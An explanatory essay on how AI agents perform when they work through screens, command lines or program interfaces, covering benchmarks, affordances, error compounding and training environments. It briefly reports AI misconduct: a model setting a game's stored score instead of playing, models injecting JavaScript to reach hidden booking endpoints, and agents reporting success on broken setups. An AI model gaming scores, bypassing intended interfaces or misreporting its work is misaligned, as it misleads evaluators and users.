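# How AI agents perform when the tool interfaces they rely on are missing

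## Interfaces, affordances and legacy systems

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to software that lets it act. It can run a program, fill in a form or move a robot arm, then look at the result and choose its next action. How much it gets done depends partly on the model and partly on its interface with the system it acts on, meaning what it can observe of that system and what actions it can take on it. Agents do much of their work through interfaces that programmers built for other programs, but a great deal of software has only a screen for people, and many machines have only knobs and switches. How well agents work without program interfaces matters to offices with thirty-year-old software and to anyone who tests agents for safety on systems that have those interfaces.

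### One task through three interfaces

An agent might have to update a supplier's address in an accounting program that a company has used since the 1990s.

Suppose the program has a tool API (application programming interface), a set of documented functions that another program can call with named inputs to get structured results. The agent reads the description of each function and writes a call such as `update_supplier(id=4471, street="9 Quay Road")`, without ever seeing a window. The function returns the updated record if the change goes through and a typed error if it doesn't. A typed error is a message from a fixed list, such as `RECORD_LOCKED`, which means the agent should try again later, or `SUPPLIER_NOT_FOUND`, which means it should look up the number again. A typed call also lets the service check who is calling, validate the inputs and log the request, as Zhu and Cai (2026) point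 out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

Without the API, the agent has to use the program's graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus designed for people. An agent that operates software through screen, mouse and keyboard is called a computer-use agent. It may also be able to read an accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements made for screen readers. Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, in *The Accessibility Tree*, call it "a kind of API describing the page structure". Browsers build the tree from the page's code, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, and each entry has properties such as the element's name. Windows and macOS offer similar trees for desktop programs. In the accounting program, the agent searches for the supplier and opens the record. The tree might then list a text field "Street" with the value "12 Mill Lane" and a button "Save",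 currently disabled. The agent types the new street and clicks Save.

That takes four steps instead of one, and no function returns an error code at the end. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, a survey by Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), lists other ways for an agent to check the result. It can compare screenshots from before and after the click, or compare the two trees for elements that have appeared or changed. Some platforms also supply return values and exceptions. If the program rejects the postcode, a new window with a line of text appears in the tree, and the agent has to read the text and work out which field is wrong.

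When the program runs on a server that staff reach by remote desktop, the agent receives only a picture of the screen and can send back only mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. It must read the labels off the image and, for every click, find the exact place on the screen that "the Save button" refers to, a problem known as grounding. Failure is also harder to recognise. If the picture does not change after a click, the click may have missed, the server may be slow, or the program may have saved the record silently. Zhu and Cai note that keyboard focus, timing, window layout and hidden application state all affect what a click does. If the telephone field has focus when the agent expects the street field to have it, the agent will type the street into the telephone field, and only a close look at the picture will reveal the mistake. The safest check is to close the record, search for the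 supplier again and read the address back.

Many systems also have a command-line interface (CLI), which takes typed commands and returns text. An agent using a CLI avoids the problem of grounding but must know or discover the commands.

Whichever route the agent takes, the model reaches the program through a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and observations. The harness determines, for example, whether the model receives the tree, the screenshot or both. Zhu and Cai therefore attribute any reported result to the whole configured system, which includes the model, the harness, the environment and the user who delegates the task. They cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers argued that their redesigned commands and feedback materially shaped its behaviour.

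Software owners can also add the missing interface. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an accounting application whose users click through dialog boxes to produce a financial report. A wrapper, software that gives an existing program a new interface without rewriting it, could let an agent produce the same report with a single call, `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)`. The wrapper may still work through the old screens, in which case it can break when they change.

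### What "affordance" means

Researchers often describe these differences with the term "affordance", which the American perceptual psychologist James Gibson coined for something that belongs to an environment and an animal together. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, defines the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, so the right height differs between a child and an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube with one hand, but can grasp a ten-inch one only if it has a handle. Some affordances also depend on the animal's abilities. Deep water, for example, affords swimming only to creatures equipped for it "by nature or by learning".

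The cognitive scientist Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988, and its meaning shifted as designers began to say they had "put an affordance" on a screen when they had drawn a button. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) objected that he had meant perceived affordances, the actions that a user believes are possible. A computer with a mouse affords clicking on every pixel of the screen, whatever the designer draws there. Users rely on convention and feedback to know which clicks do something useful. In *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008), he urged designers to forget affordances and provide "signifiers", perceivable signs of what one can do. An agent using a remote desktop depends entirely on such signs, because it can click anywhere but has to work out where to click from what was drawn for human eyes.

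Work on AI agents has mostly gone back to the relational sense. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, define it formally for robots. Let *s* be the state in which the robot starts and *o* an abstract action such as "pick up the orange block". The intended result is a probability distribution over courses of events *τ*, and the real result is another. A set of pairs (*s*, *o*) counts as an affordance set if, for every pair in it,

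d( P_intended(τ | s, o), P_true(τ | s, o) ) ≤ ζ

where *d* measures the distance between the two distributions and *ζ* is the tolerance. With the robot hand beside the block, "pick up the block" satisfies the condition. From across the room the same command closes the gripper on air, and the pair drops out of the set. Abstract actions of this sort are robot skills, ready-made functions that hide the motor control beneath them; an embodied agent, one that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated physical space, often plans with them.

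An agent can also be wrong about its affordances. In a simulated block-stacking task, Khetarpal and colleagues gave a planner a perfect model of the world and varied only how accurately it knew which actions were possible. When that knowledge was inaccurate enough, the search for a plan failed completely.

AI safety researchers use the word "affordance" more broadly still. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on AI systems that escape human control, applies it to anything in an AI system's environment that the system can use to affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Developers can grant or withhold these affordances. A safety test in an idealized environment, with cleaner interfaces, state or feedback than the agent will encounter in its work, therefore examines the agent with only one set of affordances.

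In Gibson's sense, which is the useful one for software, an affordance is an action that an environment makes possible for a given agent, whether or not the agent notices it.

### What an environment can lack

A low-affordance environment gives an agent few direct actions, little readable state or little feedback. It may also lack documentation. Any of these shortages can occur without the others.

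An interface may lack a direct action for a goal that is simple to state. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares phone agents that tap the screen with agents that type commands. The typing agents led by roughly 41 percentage points on tasks that combine several filters, and by roughly 52 on tasks that add up and rank many items. A single shell command can sum a thousand rows, which no touchscreen gesture can do. The 45 tasks were chosen to favour the command line, so the results illustrate the mechanism but are little evidence of how often it matters.

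An interface's state is unreadable when the information exists but does not reach the agent. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) distinguishes what an interface shows on screen from what it declares in its code. A menu may look complete to a person even though its choices are added to the page's code only when someone opens it. Gao built sixty interactive components in plain HTML and again with eight popular component libraries, keeping the tasks the same. A mid-tier model completed 91% of the tasks in plain HTML and between 68% and 87% with the libraries. In a separate sequence of repairs, correcting the declared roles and names raised success from 43% to 67%, and also exposing choices and state raised it to 90%.

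Many sites give feedback on a change with a "toast", a small message that fades after a few seconds. An agent that takes its next screenshot too late misses the message and can't tell whether the change succeeded. In Gao's study, two of three attempts succeeded with a toast built in plain HTML, and none succeeded with toasts built using three of the libraries. Three attempts per condition is a very small sample, but the difference is in the expected direction.

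Documentation explains what the screen and the function list don't make clear, such as which menu holds a setting or what a field code means. Another of Gao's experiments tested its effect separately, using a set of pages Gao wrote for the purpose. Agents succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts with the pages alone, and in all 60 when they were also given a separate file of written instructions, with the pages unchanged. Additional accessibility labels and structured data made no difference (45 of 60).

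Software of any age can have these shortages. A legacy system is one still in use whose age, design or missing support makes it hard to change or to connect to others. Many legacy systems are poor environments for agents, but old web pages can be easier for an agent than newer ones because their code is simpler, and the code of an old page of text and plain links describes nearly everything the page displays. New software can be very hard for agents. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on RenderDoc, a current tool for inspecting how a graphics card draws an image. None of the four agents that worked through commands completed more than 17.1% of the tasks. On Godot, a program for making games that is also current, three of the same four completed every task. The results differed because of what the available commands covered in each program.

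### The interface gap and the causes of failure

To measure how much an interface matters, one has to hold everything else still. For a fixed model and a fixed task, the interface gap is

interface gap = S(API) − S(GUI)

where *S* is the success rate over repeated attempts. If a model changes the supplier's address in 95 attempts out of 100 through the API and in 70 through the GUI, the gap is 25 percentage points. The scoring has to match as well. A strict score counts only tasks completed in full, while a partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, and the two can produce different gaps from the same attempts.

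Zhou and colleagues used a similar design, with a command line in place of the API. They gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, keeping the goal, starting state and final check the same for both interfaces, and rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired outcome. Under strict scoring, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 59.1% through the GUI and 24.3% through commands, a drop of about 35 points. The harness changed along with the interface, which may account for some of the difference. Whether agents do better or worse with a programmatic interface than with a GUI also depends on how complete and accurate its functions are. The ready-made command sets in this study could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints.

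However, a gap alone does not show why the agent failed to change the address. There are three possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

An agent may fail because the action it needs does not exist. Perhaps the API can read supplier records but not edit them, or the agent's login is read-only. A better model would not help unless it found a workaround, which the owner would probably not welcome. The agent may also fail because it lacks the skill to use an action that does exist. It might click beside the button, lose its place in a long form or stop before confirming. Or it may lack information. It may have no way to know that two suppliers share a name, or that the program discards changes unless the user closes the record with F10. Zhu and Cai draw part of this distinction by separating "policy competence", choosing better actions through a given interface, from "action coverage",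 having more actions to choose from.

Interventions can distinguish the causes of failure. If a practised person succeeds with the same screen and login, the action is available. If a page of instructions fixes the failure, as in Gao's experiment, the agent lacked information. Zhou and colleagues tried the remaining intervention, repairing the missing commands, and their best command-line agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the final checks to decide what to repair, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

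They also sorted 80 failures from each interface by hand. They attributed 93.8% of the command-line failures to gaps in the commands or to commands that did not behave as documented. This category covers missing information as well as missing actions, because it includes cases where the commands failed to expose some rule of the application. Of the GUI failures, 61.3% were in carrying out the sequence of steps and 38.7% were in finding the right control. Most of these look like failures of skill, since the controls were there. But an agent that applies steps in the wrong order may never have come across the right order, and a manual might have helped it as much as better clicking.

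Skill and information are also hard to separate because a model retains a good deal of information from its training. It may have learned the menus of a popular spreadsheet program but nothing about a regional accounting package, so a screen that gives no guidance would be adequate only for the spreadsheet task.

Agents may fail where tool APIs are missing because the actions they need do not exist, because they lack skill, or because they lack information. If they lack skill, training on rich APIs might be the cause. An agent with long practice in calling documented functions might have had too little practice with screens, or might have learned habits that mislead it there, such as assuming that errors will always be reported. But screens might also be harder for any agent, however it was trained. Worse performance on screens than on APIs is compatible with all of these explanations, so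 attributing it to training would require comparing models that differ in little else.

There are three competing views of the problem. The first is that an agent's competence depends largely on its interface, so success with good APIs is weak evidence of how well it will do without them. The second is that the interface will matter less as general capability improves, until a strong enough model can work with anything a person can. The third is that the software should change. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) objects that agents today "must infer affordances from human-oriented user interfaces" and proposes that websites declare their actions and state in the page's code.

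## The view that agents' competence depends on their interface

On this view, much of what looks like an agent's skill comes from its interface. A model that repairs large programs may succeed partly because programming tools give it exact text, reliable commands and clear error messages, and it loses that help when it has only a screen. The view fits a pattern in which AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble operating an ordinary computer. In *Computer Use* (2025), Yu Su compared this pattern to Moravec's paradox, the observation from robotics that things people do effortlessly can be very hard for machines.

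### Agents that avoid the screen

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) argues that agents meant to operate a GUI mostly avoid it. Its examples come from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks that take agents more than 250 steps on average. To book a hotel suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 injected JavaScript into the page to read the site's source, found the internal address that receives bookings, and sent the reservation straight there. Both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus bought a train ticket in the same way. To combine two pictures in the image editor GIMP, GPT-5.5 wrote a Python script. In a task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the stored score to 150 instead of playing.

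Working out a site's hidden API is much harder than pressing its "Book" button, so Steelman Labs infers that models that take the harder route cannot press buttons reliably. It also cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need ordinary reaction times and motor control. People succeed on these tasks more than 95% of the time, and models succeed far less often. The company has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it is building a "manipulator", a separate component that handles the screen while a larger model plans.

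The examples are more convincing than the inference drawn from them. An agent that can click well may still write code because it is quicker, as a programmer with a hundred rows to change would. Steelman Labs says agents bypassed most tasks, but it describes four and gives no count. *OSWorld 2.0* instead reports that agents failed by losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived mid-task and skipping verification, "rather than stumbling on basic GUI control or coding". Steelman Labs also called larger models and more tokens a dead end when the best strict score on the benchmark was 20.6%. Anthropic has since reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to a leaderboard kept by Steel, although Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading.

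Results on an older, easier benchmark are even harder to reconcile with the idea that models can't click. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the benchmark team's official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, with no accessibility tree and no separate channel for running code. Such an agent can still open a terminal window on the screen and type into it. Epoch AI reviewed an earlier version of the benchmark in *OSWorld* and found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal and another 30% can rely heavily on Python scripts. If the mix of tasks has stayed the same, Fable 5 would still have had to complete about three quarters of the remaining tasks mainly through the GUI, even if it completed all of these by scripting.

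Strong models can therefore use a screen, at least for short tasks. The remaining argument is that they use a program interface when they can find one, and that this raises their scores on "GUI" benchmarks. An agent that reaches an accounting program through a remote desktop doesn't get this benefit, because it has no page source to read and no internal address to discover.

### One task in 8 calls or 53 steps

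*Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, published in May 2026 by Reflex, the maker of a web application framework, compares two interfaces on one office task in an admin panel for customers, orders and reviews. The agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders and that customer's latest pending order, accept all of the customer's pending reviews, and mark the order as delivered.

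Two agents, both running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, worked on the same application with the same data. One used an open-source harness called browser-use to look at screenshots and click. The other used an API to call the functions that run when a user presses the application's buttons, and received structured results. Reflex also tried Claude Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, with the API.

| | Screen, Sonnet | API, Sonnet | API, Haiku |
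|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Steps or calls (mean) | 53 | 8 | 8 |
| Time (mean) | about 17 minutes | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Input tokens (mean) | about 551,000 | about 12,000 | about 9,500 |

The screen agent completed the task only after Reflex wrote it a 14-step walkthrough naming the menu items, tabs and fields to use. Given the same short instructions as the API agent, it had found one of the four pending reviews, accepted it and moved on. The other three were further down the page. Haiku could not complete the screen version because it could not reliably produce the output format that browser-use required. Through the API, Haiku finished in a small fraction of the time that the stronger model needed on the screen.

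The comparison covers one task, with three trials on the screen side, and comes from Reflex, a company whose product includes a plugin that generates such APIs automatically. Reflex had also shaped the API into a small set of clearly named tools, such as `list_customers`, so the test compared a good API with one particular way of using a screen. The code and raw results are public, and the large difference in cost is probably not due to chance, although the size of the ratio may be.

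An interface sets the minimum number of steps for a task, but a better agent can get closer to that minimum. Reflex concludes instead that better models will not reduce the number of steps, because the interface sets it. But in its own trials, with the same screen and the same walkthrough, the agent took 43 steps in its shortest run and 68 in its longest. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked out by hand the steps that each of OSWorld's 369 tasks requires, and found that even the leading agents of the time took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many as necessary.

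### Why screens are harder to use

Each extra step tends to make later steps slower, because most computer-use agents send the model the whole history of the task at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps can take three times as long as early ones. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate should take a person under 30 seconds.

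Most of those steps also require grounding, which an API call avoids. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, identifies grounding as the main bottleneck in web and GUI work, whereas in software engineering the bottleneck is checking the result. An accessibility tree does not always solve the problem. When Abhyankar and colleagues added one to the screenshots, a task in GIMP fell from 49 steps to 17, but a task in the word processor LibreOffice Writer rose from 21 to 50, the agent's limit. The tree for such a program can contain thousands of elements, all of which go into the prompt. They tried only one task per application, so the figures show only that adding the tree can raise or lower the number of steps.

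Interfaces can also hide state. The three reviews that Reflex's screen agent missed were in the application, but the page it saw looked complete. The API agent received a result marked as page 1 of 4. Reflex says that this "is not a model problem". That seems too generous to the model, since most people would have scrolled down to check. But the interface did make the task harder, because the screen agent had to suspect that there were more reviews without being told.

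The screen keeps changing while the model processes a screenshot, so the screenshot may be out of date before the agent has chosen where to click. An API call, by contrast, returns when the operation has finished, however long that takes. In tests by Abhyankar and colleagues, generating the accessibility tree alone took between 3 and 26 seconds. Newer systems are faster. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra averaged about 40 minutes per task in a simulation based on OSWorld 2.0, against about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a higher score. That is fast enough for a report due the next day, but too slow for a confirmation box that closes after ten seconds.

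Agents that work through screens can also fail silently, because a missed click returns no error code. Reflex's agent missed three reviews and went on to the next part of the task without reporting an error.

The last mechanism operates before anyone uses the agent. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The scoring program must be able to tell success from failure, and code is well suited to this kind of checking. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes using unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. The developers had models write several candidate tests for each task and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most.

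Screen tasks can also be scored automatically, but someone has to build the scoring system. As *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains, each OSWorld task comes with a saved copy of a virtual computer and a script that inspects its final state and returns a reward. This works when the result is a file or setting that a script can read. It is much harder for an accounting package that stores its records in a closed format, or for a website that the developers do not control. Agents are therefore easiest to train where there are good program interfaces, and one would expect them to be most skilled there.

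Training can tie an agent's skill to superficial features of an interface. The Qwen developers tested whether models could follow the tool-call formats of five coding harnesses. GLM-4.7 produced correctly formatted calls 100% of the time for one harness and never for another, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed between 87% and 100% on all five. The developers attribute such failures to training on a single format. When they trained their own model on more formats, with the amount of data unchanged, its score on real programming tasks rose. The test measured formatting, which a harness can often correct, but the training result suggests that practice with varied interfaces can make an agent's skill less dependent on any one of them.

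### How errors compound

Suppose that an agent takes each step correctly with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would manage the two versions of Reflex's task this often:

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92

0.99⁵³ ≈ 0.59

To succeed 92% of the time over 53 steps, it would need to be about 99.85% reliable at each one. Its error rate would have to fall from one step in 100 to about one in 660. An agent that seems excellent through an API could thus seem mediocre on a screen even if it were equally careful at every step, and the grounding problem suggests that it would make more mistakes per step there. (The 99% is an illustration. Reflex measured steps, not the reliability of each one.)

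The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but neither is true in practice. Errors cluster in difficult tasks. If the agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half the tasks and 98.1% on the other half, its average is still 99%, but it completes about 66% of the 53-step tasks instead of 59%.

Recovery matters more. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its chance of success becomes

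[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. With *p* at 99% and 53 steps, repairing half of all mistakes raises success from 59% to 77%. Repairing 85% of them raises it to 92%, which is as good as the 8-step task without any repairs.

Real recovery rates depend on the interface. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding agent whose edits went through a syntax checker, which rejected broken edits and returned an error message. When the agent set out to make an edit, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but this fell to 57.2% after a first failed try. With a recovery rate of 57%, the formula gives about 80% success over 53 steps. That agent was told about every rejected edit. On a screen where a missed click produces no message, *r* could be much lower, because an agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't noticed.

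Even so, the simple formula greatly underestimates the best current agents. Epoch AI found that most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten steps. If Claude Fable 5 took ten steps per task, its 86% success rate implies 98.5% reliability per step, and the formula predicts that it would complete about 2% of 250-step tasks. If it took 25 steps per task, the formula predicts about 22%. Fable 5.1, a slightly newer model, completed 41.7% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Some of its steps were probably code, but the gap between its result and these predictions suggests that strong agents catch many of their own mistakes.

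### Redesigned commands and the plain shell

The syntax checker was part of a larger experiment that became the best-known evidence for the interface view. In 2024 coding agents usually worked through a Linux shell, the standard command line. Yang and colleagues argued that language models are a new kind of user with their own needs, and designed a set of commands for them. A file viewer displayed 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines and immediately showed the result, which the usual shell commands don't do. Searches returned a short summary, or a message requesting a more specific search if there were more than 50 matches.

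GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of 300 real bug reports from open-source Python projects with the plain shell and 18.0% with the new commands. Removing the syntax checker reduced the score to 15.0%, and removing the editor reduced it to 10.3%. Yang and colleagues also tried a search tool that showed one match at a time, modelled on those in code editors made for people. It scored 12.0%, worse than having no special search tool (15.7%), because the agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget. The full design solved 21 more tasks than the plain shell, a small gain in absolute terms, though large given that the model was unchanged.

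Stronger models have since done far better without those commands. The same project released *mini-swe-agent*, a harness of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a shell. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-swe-agent had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bug reports. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 with the same harness in September 2026, after which Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had scored 23.2% on the same tasks with the specially designed commands, so the gain from better models was roughly ten times the gain from better commands.

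The 97% figure calls for some caution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "flawed" and estimates that 5 to 10% of its tasks contain errors, so some of the highest scores may come from models having seen these public projects in training. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tasks written from scratch to limit that problem, also runs every model through the plain shell, according to Epoch AI.

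Vals AI lists scores for a few models in both a bare harness, which has only a shell, and a commercial one, and the scores are higher in the bare harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with the shell alone and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the shell and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. In both cases the shell runs took about four times as long and cost at least twice as much, so the models may have scored higher because they did more work.

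On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, richer tools still help. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI models in a shell-only harness and in Codex. The Qwen developers ran other models with both mini-SWE-agent and the original SWE-agent.

| Model | Shell only | Richer tools | Difference (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | Center for AI Safety |
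| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.2% | 51.6% | 1.4 | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 50.5% | 7.5 | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.4% | 46.0% | 13.6 | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* |

The models that perform best with only a bare shell gain the least from a richer interface. Six models are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if models need well-designed interfaces less as they become more capable.

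Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, are harder to interpret. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collected public results for 20 models, each tested in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 percentage points. Strong models also varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 58.0% to 76.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. The interface can account for only part of the 13.6 points, because harnesses also differ in their prompts, memory and rules for when to stop, and because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of harnesses tried.

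All these coding results come from agents that had a shell, which is already a very useful interface. It returns exact text, reports many errors and lets the agent run tests. If a useful command is missing, a strong model can write it. The agents' success with a plain shell shows that such models no longer need an interface designed specially for them, which counts strongly against the 2024 version of the view. But it is little evidence of how agents would perform with a program that offers only a picture of its windows.

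Results from websites are closer to that case. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of shops, forums and similar sites, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores for GPT-4o from 19.2% to 54.6%, depending on the harness. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% in a general-purpose browser harness and 71.6% in a specialised one. The systems differ in their search methods and retries as well as in what the model sees and can do, so the interface accounts for at most the full gap between harnesses, which is about 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

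## The view that general capability makes the interface matter less

In 2024, computer-use agents often missed the button they meant to press. Some developers drew numbered boxes over the elements in each screenshot so the model could answer with a number instead of pointing, and others added a separate model to do the pointing. The strongest models no longer need either aid, and Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, think that special interfaces will also become unnecessary. They expect sufficiently capable agents to reach the "same task performance with either interface", GUI or API.

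This view is attractive because an agent that needs only a picture of the screen, a mouse and a keyboard can use any program that a person can, including a 1990s accounting package that nobody will write a wrapper for. In *Qwen-CUA*, Shuai Bai, Tianyi Bai and colleagues (2026) make this argument for an Alibaba model that receives only screenshots, and they list legacy systems among the software that "often expose functionality only visually".

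Aggarwal and Welleck divide agents' progress over the past two years into three phases. Agents first learned to find things on a screen, then trained on whole tasks with reinforcement learning, and are now becoming faster. They argue more broadly that embodied AI can follow the same path, and to support this they entered a computer-use agent in four computer-vision competitions.

### Finding things on a screen

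Developers teach grounding with examples that pair a screenshot and a description with the right place to click. Labelling millions of screenshots by hand would take far too long, so Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, took the labels from web pages. A browser calculates the rectangle each button occupies in order to draw it, which gives the correct click without anyone having to look at the screenshot. If a Save button runs from 1,180 to 1,260 pixels across and from 640 to 672 down, the correct click is the centre of that rectangle, (1220, 656).

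The descriptions took more work, because people refer to the same button in many ways. Gou and colleagues took some descriptions from the page's code, such as the visible text or the accessibility label. They generated others, such as "hollow heart", with a model that reads images, and used a set of rules to add each element's position relative to its neighbours. Together with existing Android collections, the data contained 10 million labelled elements in 1.3 million screenshots.

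The resulting model, UGround, receives a screenshot and a question asking for the coordinates of an element, such as the Save button. It answers in ordinary text, for example "(1220, 656)", generating the digits one after another. With enough training, plain text was precise enough, even though a screen of a thousand by a thousand pixels is effectively a continuous space, as Aggarwal and Welleck note. UGround only located targets and relied on a second model to plan the steps and describe each target, whereas current models do both jobs.

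On ScreenSpot, a test of 1,272 single instructions, UGround found the right element 73.3% of the time, against 18.3% for GPT-4o. UGround was trained on data from web pages and Android phones, yet on desktop screens it found 82.5% of text elements and 63.6% of icons and other controls. So at least the ability to locate elements carried over to a kind of screen it had not trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test with screens from professional software, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

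Gou and colleagues also argue that screenshots are better input than code or accessibility trees, which are often incomplete. They cite a survey that found accessibility errors on 95.9% of a million home pages. But they overstate the case when they call the visual rendering "information-complete", because a screenshot leaves out whatever is further down the page, such as the reviews that Reflex's screen agent missed.

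### Practice environments with checkable results

An agent that clicks accurately may still fail to finish a task, so in the second phase agents practised whole tasks. An expert needs hours to build such a task by hand, with its starting state and scoring script.

In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had coding agents build the environments. Each environment consists of a settings file and three scripts, which install a program, fill it with realistic data, and prepare the starting point of a particular task. One agent wrote the scripts, started the program and collected screenshots as evidence that it worked. These agents often reported success when the program was stuck in a setup wizard or full of placeholder data, so a second agent audited the evidence against a checklist and sent back the faults. For each program, an agent then wrote about five tasks and tried them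 out, and a cheaper model wrote about 75 more in the same style. After filtering, 12,103 tasks remained across 200 programs.

To score an attempt, the checker uses information that the agent doesn't have. In one task, the agent must add up the flight time of a certain operator in October 2023. The setup data contain two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, along with flights from other operators and months, so the checker knows that the answer is 135. A model that reads images then goes through the agent's attempt with a weighted checklist:

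score = Σ *wᵢcᵢ*

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the agent completed item *i* and 0 if it did not, and *wᵢ* is the number of points for that item. The score drops to zero if the agent bypassed the program's own interface, for instance by editing its data files. In a sample of 60 attempts the checker agreed with human judges 93.3% of the time, so it was wrong about once in fifteen attempts. Scoring scripts written by a model did much worse, with 43.3% agreement.

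Aggarwal and colleagues used their tasks to train a small model by imitation. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, built a similar system for reinforcement learning, where a bad scoring program does more damage because the model learns to satisfy it. If the same agent prepares the correct end state and writes the scoring program, the program tends to check whether someone repeated the agent's steps. *CUA-Gym* therefore uses one agent to build the starting and finished states and another to write the scoring program without seeing the first agent's scripts. The two agents revise their work until the program can tell the states apart. The system produced 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites.

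During training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with each other. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / *σ*

where *r̄* is the mean reward of the group and *σ* its standard deviation (plus, in practice, a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For this reason Bai and colleagues kept only tasks on which some but not all of eight trial attempts succeeded. They built about 40,000 tasks and had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors to run them.

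Agents can't practise on all software. A program's state can be hard to read when scoring the result, and some programs require payment, an online account or special hardware. Aggarwal and colleagues started from about 16,600 programs that people use at work and found about 3,400 that they could run without any of those three. When an important program didn't qualify, they substituted the closest one that did. An agent trained this way would probably never have practised on a licensed accounting package from the 1990s, only on something like it.

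### Speed

The third phase is the least complete. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on identical virtual machines, using 50 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition of OSWorld. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed about 90 seconds per task. It was this fast partly because it batches actions, sending several clicks and keystrokes together before looking at the screen again. Astra averaged 5.9 batches per task, or about 15 seconds per batch. Limiting Astra to one action per reply at its highest tested setting left its score at 91.6% but raised the average time from 127 to 183 seconds. Wang and colleagues found that their models began batching during reinforcement learning, which shortened their attempts by 33 to 45%.

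More reasoning sometimes saves time too. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort but 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

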